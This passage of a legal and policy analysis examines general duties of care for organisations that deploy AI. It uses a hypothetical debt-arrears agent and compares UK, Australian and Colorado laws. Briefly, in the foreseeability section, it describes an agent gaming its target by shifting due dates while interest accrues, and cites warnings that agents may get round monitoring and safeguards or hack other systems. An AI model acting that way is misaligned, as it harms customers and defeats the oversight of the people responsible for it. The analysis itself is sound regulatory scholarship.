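The evidence on hidden harm is the most worrying for AI. HSE estimates that about 13,000 people a year die from lung disease and cancer caused by past exposures at work, roughly 100 times the number who die in workplace accidents. Many of those exposures happened decades ago, some before 1974, so the deaths don't measure how well today's law works, but they show how much harm can build up unseen. A general duty formally covers slow harm, but a firm has little to react to until the harm appears, so the law needs to require tests or measurements in the meantime.

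Under a general duty, a large bank can spread the cost of working out its own precautions over millions of customers, whereas a small lender may pay nearly as much for advice that covers a few thousand. In Britain, self-employed people die in work accidents at about three times the rate of employees, and differences in industry explain only part of the gap. This is a reason not to assume that a duty written for large employers will also work for the smallest businesses, though it doesn't prove that general duties fail them, because the self-employed also work under detailed rules.

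Prescriptive rules alone do not make a weak regulator effective. The New York department had to check whether a company had published an audit with the right contents, which is about as easy as enforcement gets, and it still missed most of the potential problems. A general duty would have been harder to enforce, because staff would have had to judge whether each hiring tool was fair. California's inspections suggest that a government that can afford only one improvement may do better to hire inspectors than to redraft the law.

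The conditions that favour rules often occur alongside those that favour general duties. A small lender with a new kind of AI agent needs the precision of rules, but its regulator may not yet know which rules to write. The regulator can combine the two forms by writing rules for the few precautions it is sure about and leaving the rest to a general duty. A process duty then makes firms collect evidence that helps the regulator decide which rules to add. British safety law, the Consumer Duty and American workplace law all combine general duties with more specific requirements. Kaplow's analysis also supports combining them, since it favours rules for situations that recur often and standards for those that don't.

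For example, the arrears agent agreed 2,150 unaffordable plans a year, of which 1,200 were with customers in acute distress. A rule requiring the lender to pass such customers to staff could prevent at most those 1,200, and fewer if the agent often failed to recognise distress. The other 950 had various causes, such as mistyped wages, and no regulator could write a rule for each. Under the general duty, the lender would still have to look for those causes and fix the ones it could reasonably control.

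When a regulator combines prescriptive rules with a general duty, a lender that has followed every rule will feel cheated if the regulator then uses the general duty against it, and may spend heavily on lawyers to avoid that. The regulator can reduce this problem by stating which risks each rule is meant to settle. If the rule on distressed customers settles only the question of when to transfer them, the lender can rely on it for that decision, but not to excuse leaving them on hold for three hours.

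## Foreseeing and controlling harm from autonomous AI

Both British duties assume that the dutyholder can work out what might go wrong and do something about it. That is harder with an AI agent, which chooses its own way of reaching the goal its user sets. The objection to a general duty for AI deployers can be put as an argument:

1. It is fair to hold an organisation responsible for harm only if it could have foreseen and controlled the risk.
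2. An organisation that uses autonomous AI often can't do either.
3. A duty that ignores this is unfair, because deployers answer for harm they could not prevent. A duty that allows for it is empty, because deployers can excuse almost any failure as unforeseeable.

Reed and colleagues make a similar case, citing the law professor Andrew Selbst, who argued that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. They conclude that foresight and control may become an increasingly unworkable basis for holding deployers responsible, but they don't conclude that deployers should escape responsibility.

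The claim about fairness is too strong. If an employee carelessly injures somebody in the course of the job, the employer must pay compensation, however well it chose and trained that employee. Lawyers usually justify this by pointing out that the employer profits from the work and can insure against the loss. The claim is much more convincing for fines than for a duty to put things right, since a lender fined £2 million for something it could not have prevented would not deserve the fine and would learn nothing from it.

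### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Any lender can predict that an AI agent agreeing repayment plans with customers in arrears will sometimes agree one that the customer can't afford, even though nobody can predict exactly what the agent will write in its next conversation.

Under negligence law, a defendant can already be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm without being able to foresee exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while a boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

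The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, consulted in January 2026 on a draft legal statement about liability for AI harms. The draft applies the ordinary law of negligence to AI, so a victim must show that the defendant should have foreseen that kind of harm. The defendant must be a person or company because an AI system has no legal personality. The Taskforce's statements do not bind courts, but a High Court judge relied on its 2019 statement when deciding that bitcoin is property.

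It is difficult to decide how broadly to describe the "kind" of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but a minute or two later the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted over a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and the worker lost. That decision is hard to reconcile with the case in which an unexpected explosion counted as a burn.

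The same choice of how specifically to describe the failure could decide most cases about AI. A description as broad as "the agent may harm a customer" makes every such harm foreseeable and the duty unfair, while one as narrow as "the agent will take 'I'll manage somehow' as consent" makes hardly anything foreseeable at launch, so the duty requires almost nothing. A sensible description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, a lender that foresees that "the agent may rely on a wrong income figure" can check the figure against its own records, whatever the customer typed.

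Some failures would still surprise a careful lender. Suppose the lender tells the agent to reduce missed payments, and the agent keeps moving customers' due dates so that no payment ever counts as missed, while interest builds up. AI researchers have known for years that systems find shortcuts like this, but a small lender might not. Reed and colleagues add that a single breach is little help in predicting whether the same agent, or a similar one, will do it again. They are right about the exact action, but a breach is more helpful in predicting the kind of failure, because once one lender has reported the trick with due dates, others can look for it.

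### Controlling what the agent is able to do

The lender can't supervise every one of 200,000 conversations a year, but it can decide which customers the agent deals with and what the agent may do without approval. For example, the lender's loan system could reject any plan above £150 a month until a member of staff has approved it. The limit works whatever the agent says or why. If a tenth of conversations ended in a plan above the limit, staff would check 20,000 plans a year. At ten minutes each, that would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of two full-time staff.

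Reed and colleagues argue that deployers must use technical means to keep an agent within the limits they expect, and that a policy of reviewing its decisions is not enough. A £150 limit, for example, should be set in a system that the agent has no power to change. Instructing the agent not to exceed £150 is much weaker, because the agent may misread the instruction or find a way round it. Reed and colleagues also warn that training can encourage agents to get round monitoring and safeguards in pursuit of a goal, and cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

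Limits on permissions do not control what the agent says. The agent could frighten a customer with a false threat of bailiffs without touching the account. It could also do harm through a series of small, permitted steps, as in the due-date example.

The lender still decides whether to deploy the agent. If it cannot predict how the agent will behave, it at least knows that it can't, and it can start with a small trial. If a fault affects one conversation in 50, a trial of 2,000 conversations would harm about 40 people, compared with 4,000 in a year of normal use.

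A duty of reasonable care compares an AI agent with the alternatives, which also cause harm. Human staff make mistakes, and customers who wait three weeks for a call may run up charges. A critic could object that the duty amounts to a ban, since every agent is unpredictable to some degree, but unpredictability alone is not a breach.

### What each company knows when the model changes

In the arrears example, three companies share the knowledge and control that the duty assumes the lender has.

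| | What it knows | What it can change | What it sees after a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model company** | How it trained the model, and the model's general weaknesses | The model, and how long the old version stays available | Results on general tests, with little on debt |
| **Supplier** | The agent's instructions, tools and test results | The instructions and tools, and often the model version | Whether the agent still passes the supplier's tests |
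| **Lender** | Customers' circumstances, complaints and payments | The agent's permissions, the customers it deals with and whether to use it | More or fewer plans at once, and broken plans weeks later |

Suppose the model company releases an update that makes the model warmer and less argumentative, which most users like. The supplier's instructions tell the agent to end each conversation with a plan. The old model questioned implausible offers, but the new one accepts them.

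The model company had no particular reason to test negotiations about debt. The supplier reran its usual tests, in which every simulated customer reports their income accurately, and the agent passed them all. The lender saw shorter conversations and more payment plans, which looked like success until the first payments failed a month later, after the agent had held nearly 17,000 more conversations.

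Reed and colleagues describe failures like this, which result from individually reasonable choices and for which nobody is fully morally responsible. Preventing this failure did not require full information, though they are right that nobody had it. The model company could have announced the change and kept the old version available for a few months. The supplier could have tested how the new version handled customers who offer too much. The lender could have refused the update until it saw those results. Each step is a small burden compared with a month of bad plans, although the lender's depends on the other two companies telling it about the update.

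### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, who had led the regulator's work on the Consumer Duty, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, drew on 140 written submissions and set out five roles that a person can have alongside an AI system:

- **Operator:** uses the AI as a tool.
- **Collaborator:** plans and acts together with it.
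- **Consultant:** decides after the AI has made a recommendation.
- **Approver:** authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- **Observer:** monitors results while the AI acts within agreed limits.

Mills finds that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime work well while people remain operators, collaborators or consultants. They become harder to apply when people only approve what the AI does, and harder still when people only observe. At that point, a firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control, and harm may occur before customers notice it. Staff are already observers of the arrears agent, because it agrees plans without asking them. The £150 limit would make them approvers again for the largest plans.

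Mills warns of a potential gap between what AI systems do and the regulator's ability to identify who was responsible in practice, but he also says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when a model's behaviour is partly outside their direct control. People do not agree on what an accountable manager has to do. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manager responsible for credit applications or complaints could be accountable for outcomes that AI tools help to produce, and that widespread use of AI could involve several managers at once. No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, but respondents wanted clearer guidance on the "reasonable steps" expected of managers.

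Mills recommended that the FCA consider:

- explaining how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply as AI becomes more autonomous, and expecting firms to keep testing after launch
- reviewing, within three to six months, the effect of general-purpose AI tools that fall outside its remit
- asking the government for stronger powers over critical suppliers
- leading work on how AI agents prove their identity and authority, and who is liable for what they do

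Liability matters because customers may soon send their own agents to negotiate. The arrears lender would not have chosen or tested such an agent and would have no contract with its maker. *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that a firm that cannot tell who would bear a loss caused by someone else's agent will probably ask a human to confirm each step. That would protect some customers but remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

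When the FCA published the review, it said the recommendations built on its existing work, such as letting firms test AI with the regulator. It published examples of good and poor practice in October and its expectations for agentic AI in November. These partly answer the request for clarity, but the FCA generally cannot enforce the November expectations against technology providers it does not regulate. In the paper that opened Mills's inquiry, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), the FCA accepted that it is not responsible for wider oversight of AI or model providers. Closing that gap would probably require the government to act.

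### The defence that the AI acted alone

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system to choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud. One of the system's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded repayments that left many deep in debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

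According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully because no human had decided to discriminate and the result came from a poorly understood AI model. They report that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on regulatory responsibility. In 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

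The defence was weak in this case because people had chosen nationality as an indicator and officials had acted on the scores. The case is therefore of little help in judging an agent that works out a harmful method for itself.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

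The tribunal had to decide whose conduct was at issue before deciding whether that conduct was careless. "The AI did it" is a poor answer to the first question, but a deployer can still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the chatbot to go wrong in that way. If true, that would be a complete defence under the Consumer Duty's rule on foreseeable harm.

Customers may also lose a way to get compensation when software replaces staff. If a human adviser carelessly misleads a customer, the lender can be liable for the adviser's negligence even if the lender itself did nothing wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so the customer has to show that the lender was careless. Legislators could remove this difference by treating an AI agent's conduct as the lender's own when customers seek compensation.

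### Reaching the suppliers

A duty on suppliers, like section 6 of the 1974 Act, would place some of the responsibility on the companies that have the relevant knowledge, but it can't require them to provide information they don't have. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them, but Reed and colleagues point out that this information is generic. A developer can record known biases in its training data, but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The duty would be most useful for information a supplier certainly has, such as its test results and the date of the next update.

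Contracts can also help firms foresee and control harm. The FCA's outsourcing rules require many firms to ensure that a supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to data and premises. This led outsourcing companies to offer special terms for financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist such terms because the main risk is so unpredictable. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on what information to obtain, which would make it harder for suppliers to refuse. Guidance would particularly help small lenders, since a supplier that gets the same questions from many of them can prepare one set of answers.

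Britain has a critical third parties regime for the largest suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. Earlier in 2026, Addleshaw Goddard noted that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies. In July, Reed and colleagues expected it to designate major AI providers by the end of the year.

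Designation would do little to protect customers in arrears. A company that develops AI models might qualify, but the supplier of a single debt-collection agent almost certainly would not. The regime also focuses on keeping services running, but an agent could run all year without interruption and misread distressed customers throughout. In addition, many AI companies are American, and their government may object to British supervision.

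### As good as a competent human

Even if suppliers share everything they know, somebody must still decide how well an agent has to perform. Reed and colleagues propose that an agent should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Experts in the field could then judge it much as they judge one another, and firms would carry a risk similar to the one they already accept with employees.

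The precedent is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Section 2 requires ministers to set safety principles with the aim that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The precedent only partly fits the arrears lender, because regulators must authorise these vehicles before they drive themselves on the road, and crashes are easier to count than unaffordable plans. The Act also makes a company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. This supports duties on suppliers at least as much as duties on deployers.

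An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose trained staff would arrange unaffordable plans in 3% of conversations with acutely distressed customers and 1% of the others. Using the agent's failure rates from the earlier example:

| Customers | Conversations | Unaffordable plans by staff | Unaffordable plans by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In acute distress** | 10,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| **All others** | 190,000 | 1,900 | 950 |
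| **Total** | **200,000** | **2,200** | **2,150** |

The agent is slightly better than the staff overall but four times worse for the people most at risk. The standard therefore has to apply to each important group of customers as well as to the overall result.

The result also depends on whether the agent is compared with staff on a single conversation or across all of them. An agent might be better than staff overall but occasionally accept £400 a month from someone who has just said they are out of work, which no competent adviser would do. If only the overall error rate counts, that customer has no grounds for complaint, but the lender may have to withdraw an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its staff if every conversation must match a competent human's. A regulator could use the overall rates to decide whether the lender may keep the agent, and the single conversation to decide whether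 the customer gets redress.

The standard is least adequate when many firms make the same error at once. Suppose 50 lenders of the same size use the same agent, and the supplier has cut its rate of unaffordable plans to 0.5% for every group. The agent would arrange 50,000 unaffordable plans a year across all the lenders, compared with 110,000 if staff did the work. Once in five years, a model update raises the rate to 10% for two weeks before anyone notices. About 38,000 customers get unaffordable plans in those two weeks, compared with about 4,200 with staff. Averaged over the five years, the agent still arranges only about 57,000 a year, so it easily passes a test based on human performance. But debt advisers and the Ombudsman would face 20 times the usual number of victims at once, and lenders that had cut their staff would have nobody to take over.

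Shared errors can also leave people without alternatives. A borrower whom one lender wrongly rejects can usually try another, but that won't help if every lender's model has the same blind spot. Mills warns that firms with similar models could all withdraw services from the same customers. Dependence on outside suppliers is already common. Wraight (2026) cites a Bank of England and FCA survey in which third-party AI accounted for 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms.

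The Automated Vehicles Act partly addresses this problem. Besides the comparison with human drivers, its safety principles must aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. A similar test for AI in finance would cover the whole market, including how much harm could occur in a single fortnight. No single lender could apply it, because a lender can't see who else depends on the same model. The regulator would have to collect that information and require lenders to keep a way to help customers in arrears when the agent is switched off.

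## Laws that already apply a general duty to AI

Several legislatures have applied the general duty from workplace safety law to digital systems, but each has limited it to particular harms. The idea spread to AI from social media regulation.

### From factories to platforms

In 2018 and 2019 Lorna Woods, then a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed that social media companies should owe their users a duty of care. They developed the proposal for the charity Carnegie UK Trust and modelled it on the 1974 Act. They reasoned that a company designs its platform much as an employer lays out a factory, so it should look for the dangers its design creates and reduce them. Parliament would name the main harms without trying to list every one. Each company would measure harm on its service, publish a plan to reduce it, carry out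 the plan and measure again. A regulator would oversee the process.

The UK government promised a statutory duty of care in a 2019 white paper, but the Online Safety Act 2023 is much more complicated. Every platform on which users can see one another's content has six sets of duties, covering risk assessment, illegal content, reporting tools, complaints, free expression and privacy, and record-keeping. Platforms that children are likely to use have additional duties, as do the largest platforms, and search engines have a separate list. In 2022 ministers dropped planned duties about content that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics said they would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

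Specific duties gave platforms more certainty and kept Ofcom, the regulator, less involved in regulating lawful speech. But they also gave platforms less need to judge risks for themselves. Under section 49, a platform is treated as complying with a duty if it adopts the measures that Ofcom's code recommends for that duty. A platform that has done everything in the code has little legal reason to tackle a danger the code leaves out. Builders were in a similar position under Approved Document B before the Grenfell fire.

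Early results are disappointing. When Woods gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into the Act in November 2026, the chair opened by citing an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026, transcript). Nine months is a short time, and a single general duty might have done no better.

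### Grok and the gap in the Act

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, where people had used the AI chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Grok is also available as a separate app, and Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there.

The Act covers services on which users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside it if people interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom was still considering whether the app had broken the rules on age checks for pornography, but those rules govern who can see an image and do not protect the person in it. Ofcom's power to investigate therefore depended on where the user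 had typed the request, even if the same model made the same image from the same photograph.

The gap comes from defining the dutyholder by type of service. Parliament wrote many duties instead of one, but a single duty of care on "social media companies" would have missed the Grok app too. The 1974 Act mostly defines dutyholders by their relationship to the people at risk, so an employer is covered whatever software it buys.

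Closing the gap has been slow. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December, ten months after Ofcom's statement. The proposals would require more chatbots to protect people from illegal content, a narrower duty than preventing foreseeable harm.

### New South Wales and the algorithm as a workplace hazard

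New South Wales took a more direct route by amending its existing workplace safety law. The main dutyholder under that law is a "person conducting a business or undertaking". This category is broader than "employer" because the dutyholder owes duties to any worker whose activities it influences or directs, including many contractors.

The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* adds section 19(3)(c1) to the primary duty of care. The addition requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The bill defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The upper house later changed the inspection rules and the timing but left the central duties alone.

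A new section 21A deals with systems that allocate work. Its first part repeats the duty to ensure safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. Its second part requires the business to consider whether the allocation creates any of four risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
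- unlawful discrimination

Section 21A combines an outcome-based duty with a process duty. If the warehouse with the scheduling software were in Sydney, the business running it would have to consider whether its hourly targets were excessive, and it could breach that requirement before any picker was at risk. Even after considering the targets, it would still have to make the work safe. Discrimination fits this model less well because the section only requires the business to consider it. Unless the discrimination also endangers someone's health, the obligation to stop it comes from other laws.

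Critics say the amendment was unnecessary. The law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* notes that many commentators thought the existing duty already covered AI. The state's treasurer more or less agreed, telling Parliament that the bill was meant to put the matter "beyond doubt". This aim is modest, but useful if employers had been treating rotas as purely commercial decisions. *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in the law journal LSJ, predicts that compliance will depend on whether a business can explain how its system allocates work.

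The definition is also very broad. Parliament removed the word "software" to reassure businesses that the law would not cover email, but a spreadsheet formula that sorts shifts is still an algorithm. This breadth hardly matters for the safety duty, because a harmless spreadsheet would not breach it. It matters more for the inspection rights, which drew most of the opposition.

Union officials with an entry permit could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law. The amendment lets them require the business to help. This matters because officials can see an unguarded saw by walking past it, but they need someone to log in and explain the settings to find out why targets rose in March. Officials must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, and the business can refuse if helping would break another law. Business groups fear that officials will get into payroll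 files and private messages. Prosecutors in New South Wales, unlike those in Britain, have to prove that a further precaution was reasonably practicable, so they need access to the system more.

A company that unlawfully refuses an inspection can be fined up to A$66,770. In the earlier example, a cap on targets cost the warehouse £350,000 a year, roughly ten times as much. A warehouse that expected an inspection to result in a cap might therefore refuse and pay the fine, although the refusal would probably lead to a visit from a government inspector with stronger powers.

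The NSW Parliament's record of the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* shows that the bill passed on 12 February 2026 and received assent six days later. Only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines on union inspections began on assent, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW. The regulator's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says the rest of the Act, including the duties, will start on a date the government announces, at least a month after the guidelines are published. In mid-2026 the regulator was still working through three stages of consultation.

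The law firm Holding Redlich read the Act differently and thought the safety duties could start without the guidelines. Either way, the government has to set a date. Holding Redlich's *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026) confirms that section 21A still had none at the end of May. Tying the inspection power to the guidelines makes sense, but it is hard to see why a duty not to endanger workers should also wait for rules about union visits.

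### Australia's digital duty of care

The federal Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 is closer to what Woods and Perrin had in mind. Anyone who runs a covered online service must act appropriately to keep its Australian users safe, "as far as reasonably practicable", according to *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026). Covered services include social media, games, search engines, app stores and services that generate material using AI, such as chatbots. The duty would therefore cover a standalone chatbot app like Grok's, even if its users never interacted with one another.

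The Australian bill takes its qualifying words from safety law, but uses them to limit a duty to take action. A British employer must "ensure" safety so far as is reasonably practicable, which puts more weight on the result. How a regulator should apply the Australian version was in dispute until the end. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), examined whether the standard was clear enough and how far providers should take cost and privacy into account.

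Process duties support the general duty. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that platforms must write a risk assessment every year and flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. The official reason for these duties, given in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), was that existing law had not kept pace with the internet.

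The government published a draft on 8 September and took comments for two weeks. Parliament then made the bill considerably tougher:

| | September draft | Version passed in November |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum penalty** | A$109 million | 5% of global revenue |
| **Compensation** | No dedicated right to sue | Users can sue over harm from a platform's design or operation |
| **Chatbots and children** | General protections for children | A specific ban on fostering emotional dependence |

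The penalty change matters mainly for the largest companies, because five per cent of revenue exceeds A$109 million only when a company's annual worldwide revenue is above about A$2.2 billion. For a company with revenue of A$200 billion, the maximum is A$10 billion.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, introduced the chatbot amendment. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relies on reporting by *The Guardian*, explains that the amendment covers only conduct that both simulates emotional intimacy and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot in place of human relationships. A homework chatbot that tells a child "I missed you" may simulate intimacy, but someone would still have to show that this draws the child away from friends. The provider is best placed to look for evidence of this, because it can see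 which children talk to the chatbot for four hours a night.

Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026 (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026, citing the parliamentary record of the third reading). ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports votes of 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House. The bill then needed the governor-general's assent, which is a formality. In the September version, the main duty starts twelve months after assent (Australian Government, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, 2026). If that timetable survived, nobody will owe the duty before late November 2027.

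The main objection concerns speech. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that "vaguely defined" harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful material, and the opposition leader called the bill a blank cheque for political censorship. The objection has some merit, and it shows a weakness in the analogy with factories, because an employer that installs too many machine guards mostly wastes its own money, while an overcautious platform deprives its users of lawful material.

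Suppose a chatbot's filter flags 1,000 answers about eating disorders, of which 50 would do harm and the rest would help. If each harmful answer carries an expected penalty of A$10,000, allowing all 1,000 costs the provider A$500,000. If each blocked helpful answer loses the provider A$100 in revenue, blocking all 1,000 costs A$95,000. The provider will therefore block them all, and 950 people will go without help. The bill excludes some material from the duty, and the Senate committee considered how it should treat information on public health and harm reduction. Exclusions can reduce the blocking of helpful answers if the filter can recognise the excluded material.

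### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to a general duty written for AI deployers. It covered "high-risk" systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Developers owed a matching duty and had to give deployers information about their systems.

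Under the Act, a court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed each system's impact at least once a year, told people about the system, and let them appeal against an adverse decision. The state's attorney general could still prove otherwise. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip much of the paperwork under certain conditions, but they still had to take reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

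The Act's duties never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations about the burden on companies and about liability for unintended discrimination. The duties were due to begin in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed them to the end of June 2026, after talks collapsed over how developers and deployers should share liability. In December 2025 President Trump criticised the Act in an executive order against state AI laws, and in April 2026 xAI, which developed Grok, challenged the Act in court.

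In May 2026 legislators replaced the Act with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. Deployers will have to give notice when they use automated systems for important decisions, explain adverse results, and let people correct errors and ask for human review. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory risk programmes and impact assessments, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Colorado therefore provides no evidence on whether a general duty reduces harm, but its experience suggests that the division of responsibility between deployers and developers can prevent such a duty from taking effect.

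### How the four laws compare

| Law | Who owes the duty | Harm covered | Standard | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK Online Safety Act** | Platforms, search engines and pornography services | Mainly illegal content and harm to children | Mostly proportionate measures, duty by duty | Ofcom; up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| **New South Wales** | Businesses that use digital systems at work | Risks to workers' health and safety | So far as is reasonably practicable | Safety regulator and criminal courts; union inspections |
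| **Australia (federal)** | Providers of online services, including chatbots | Seriously harmful material and conduct, and harm to children | Appropriate action, as far as reasonably practicable | eSafety Commissioner; up to 5% of global revenue; private claims |
| **Colorado, 2024 (replaced)** | Deployers and developers of high-risk AI | Algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation |

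These laws leave firms considerable freedom over method, though Britain's leaves the least. Each covers only some kinds of harm, so none would clearly protect the customer in arrears who agrees to pay £400 a month and stops heating the flat. An unaffordable plan is not illegal content, and it is unlikely to count as seriously harmful material. The New South Wales Act would protect the lender's staff from an unreasonable queue of distressed callers, but it would not protect the callers themselves. Colorado's original duty might have applied if people with a disability, such as a serious mental illness, were overrepresented among the customers the agent served worst, but it would not have protected the other customers.

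A duty is clearer when it covers a narrower kind of harm. A safety inspector knows what an injury is, and courts have decades of case law on discrimination. The meaning of "seriously harmful" conduct online is much less settled, which is one reason the Australian bill drew stronger objections about vagueness than the New South Wales one. But every limit also leaves a gap, like the one Ofcom found with Grok, that someone has to notice and persuade a legislature to close.

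The laws also differ in how they treat small firms. Colorado reduced their paperwork but kept the duty. The Australian communications minister, Anika Wells, said the federal law would exempt low-risk small businesses, since a café's website is unlikely to harm anyone. Exempting a café is sensible, but risk is a better test than size because a small company can run a chatbot that thousands of children confide in.

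Only Colorado placed duties on both deployers and developers of AI as such. The New South Wales amendment does not change the duties of designers and suppliers, so a warehouse is responsible for scheduling software that it may not be able to inspect. The federal law applies to whoever runs the service. If a company puts its own name on a chatbot built on another developer's model, that will probably be the company rather than the developer.

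Both Australian laws may not last long. The conservative opposition in New South Wales has promised to repeal the digital work amendments if it wins the state election due in March 2027, and its federal counterpart has made a similar promise for 2028. A business that expects repeal within months has little reason to pay for monitoring that takes a year to set up.

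## Drafting a general duty for AI deployers

The Consumer Duty already covers the customer who agrees to pay £400 a month and stops heating the flat, but only because the FCA regulates the lender. A lawmaker who wanted every AI deployer to prevent this kind of harm would need new wording. The illustrative duty drafted here assumes a British legislature, but it borrows from Colorado and Australian law as well as the 1974 Act.

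### Who owes the duty

| Wording | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **"A person who uses AI to make, or help to make, an important decision about someone"** | The arrears agent when it sets the terms of a plan | The same agent when it wrongly tells a customer that a missed payment won't matter |
| **"An organisation that uses an AI system in its activities, or offers one to others under its own authority"** | Both of these, and the warehouse's scheduling software | The supplier that decided how hard the agent presses for payment |
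| **"Anyone with any control over how an AI system is used"** | The lender, the supplier and perhaps the model company | Very little, but each company may assume that another is acting |

The wording about important decisions resembles the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which covered AI that played a substantial part in setting the terms of a loan but generally not chatbots that only gave information. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), also leaves out routine processes such as "customer service triage". A lender could argue that its agent is only doing customer service until it agrees a plan, although bad advice before then can do just as much damage.

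The wording about control adapts section 4 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which covers anyone who controls work premises "to any extent" and requires each of them to do what is reasonable for someone in that position. This approach works better for a landlord and tenant who share a staircase than for software companies that can't see one another's work. The illustrative duty therefore applies to organisations that use or offer AI, and suppliers have a separate duty to disclose what they know.

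This wording also covers a plumber who asks a chatbot to draft invoices. The duty would require almost nothing of the plumber, because the risk is tiny, but compulsory records could be a burden. If the records cost £20,000 a year, a lender with 200,000 conversations a year pays 10p per conversation, while one with 2,000 pays £10.

Exempting firms by size would leave the small lender's customers unprotected. Since 2015, section 3 of the 1974 Act has applied to self-employed people only if regulations describe their kind of work, and the regulations can take account of whether the work may endanger others. Regulations on AI could similarly exempt low-risk uses from the paperwork but not from the duty. Colorado's new law has no exemption for small deployers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

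### Who is protected

A duty to "customers" would protect the borrower, but not a partner who lives in the same cold flat or a stranger with the same name whom the agent chases by mistake. A duty to "individuals about whom the system makes a decision" would also protect the stranger, but not the partner. Section 3 of the 1974 Act protects people "who may be affected", and similar wording would cover all three.

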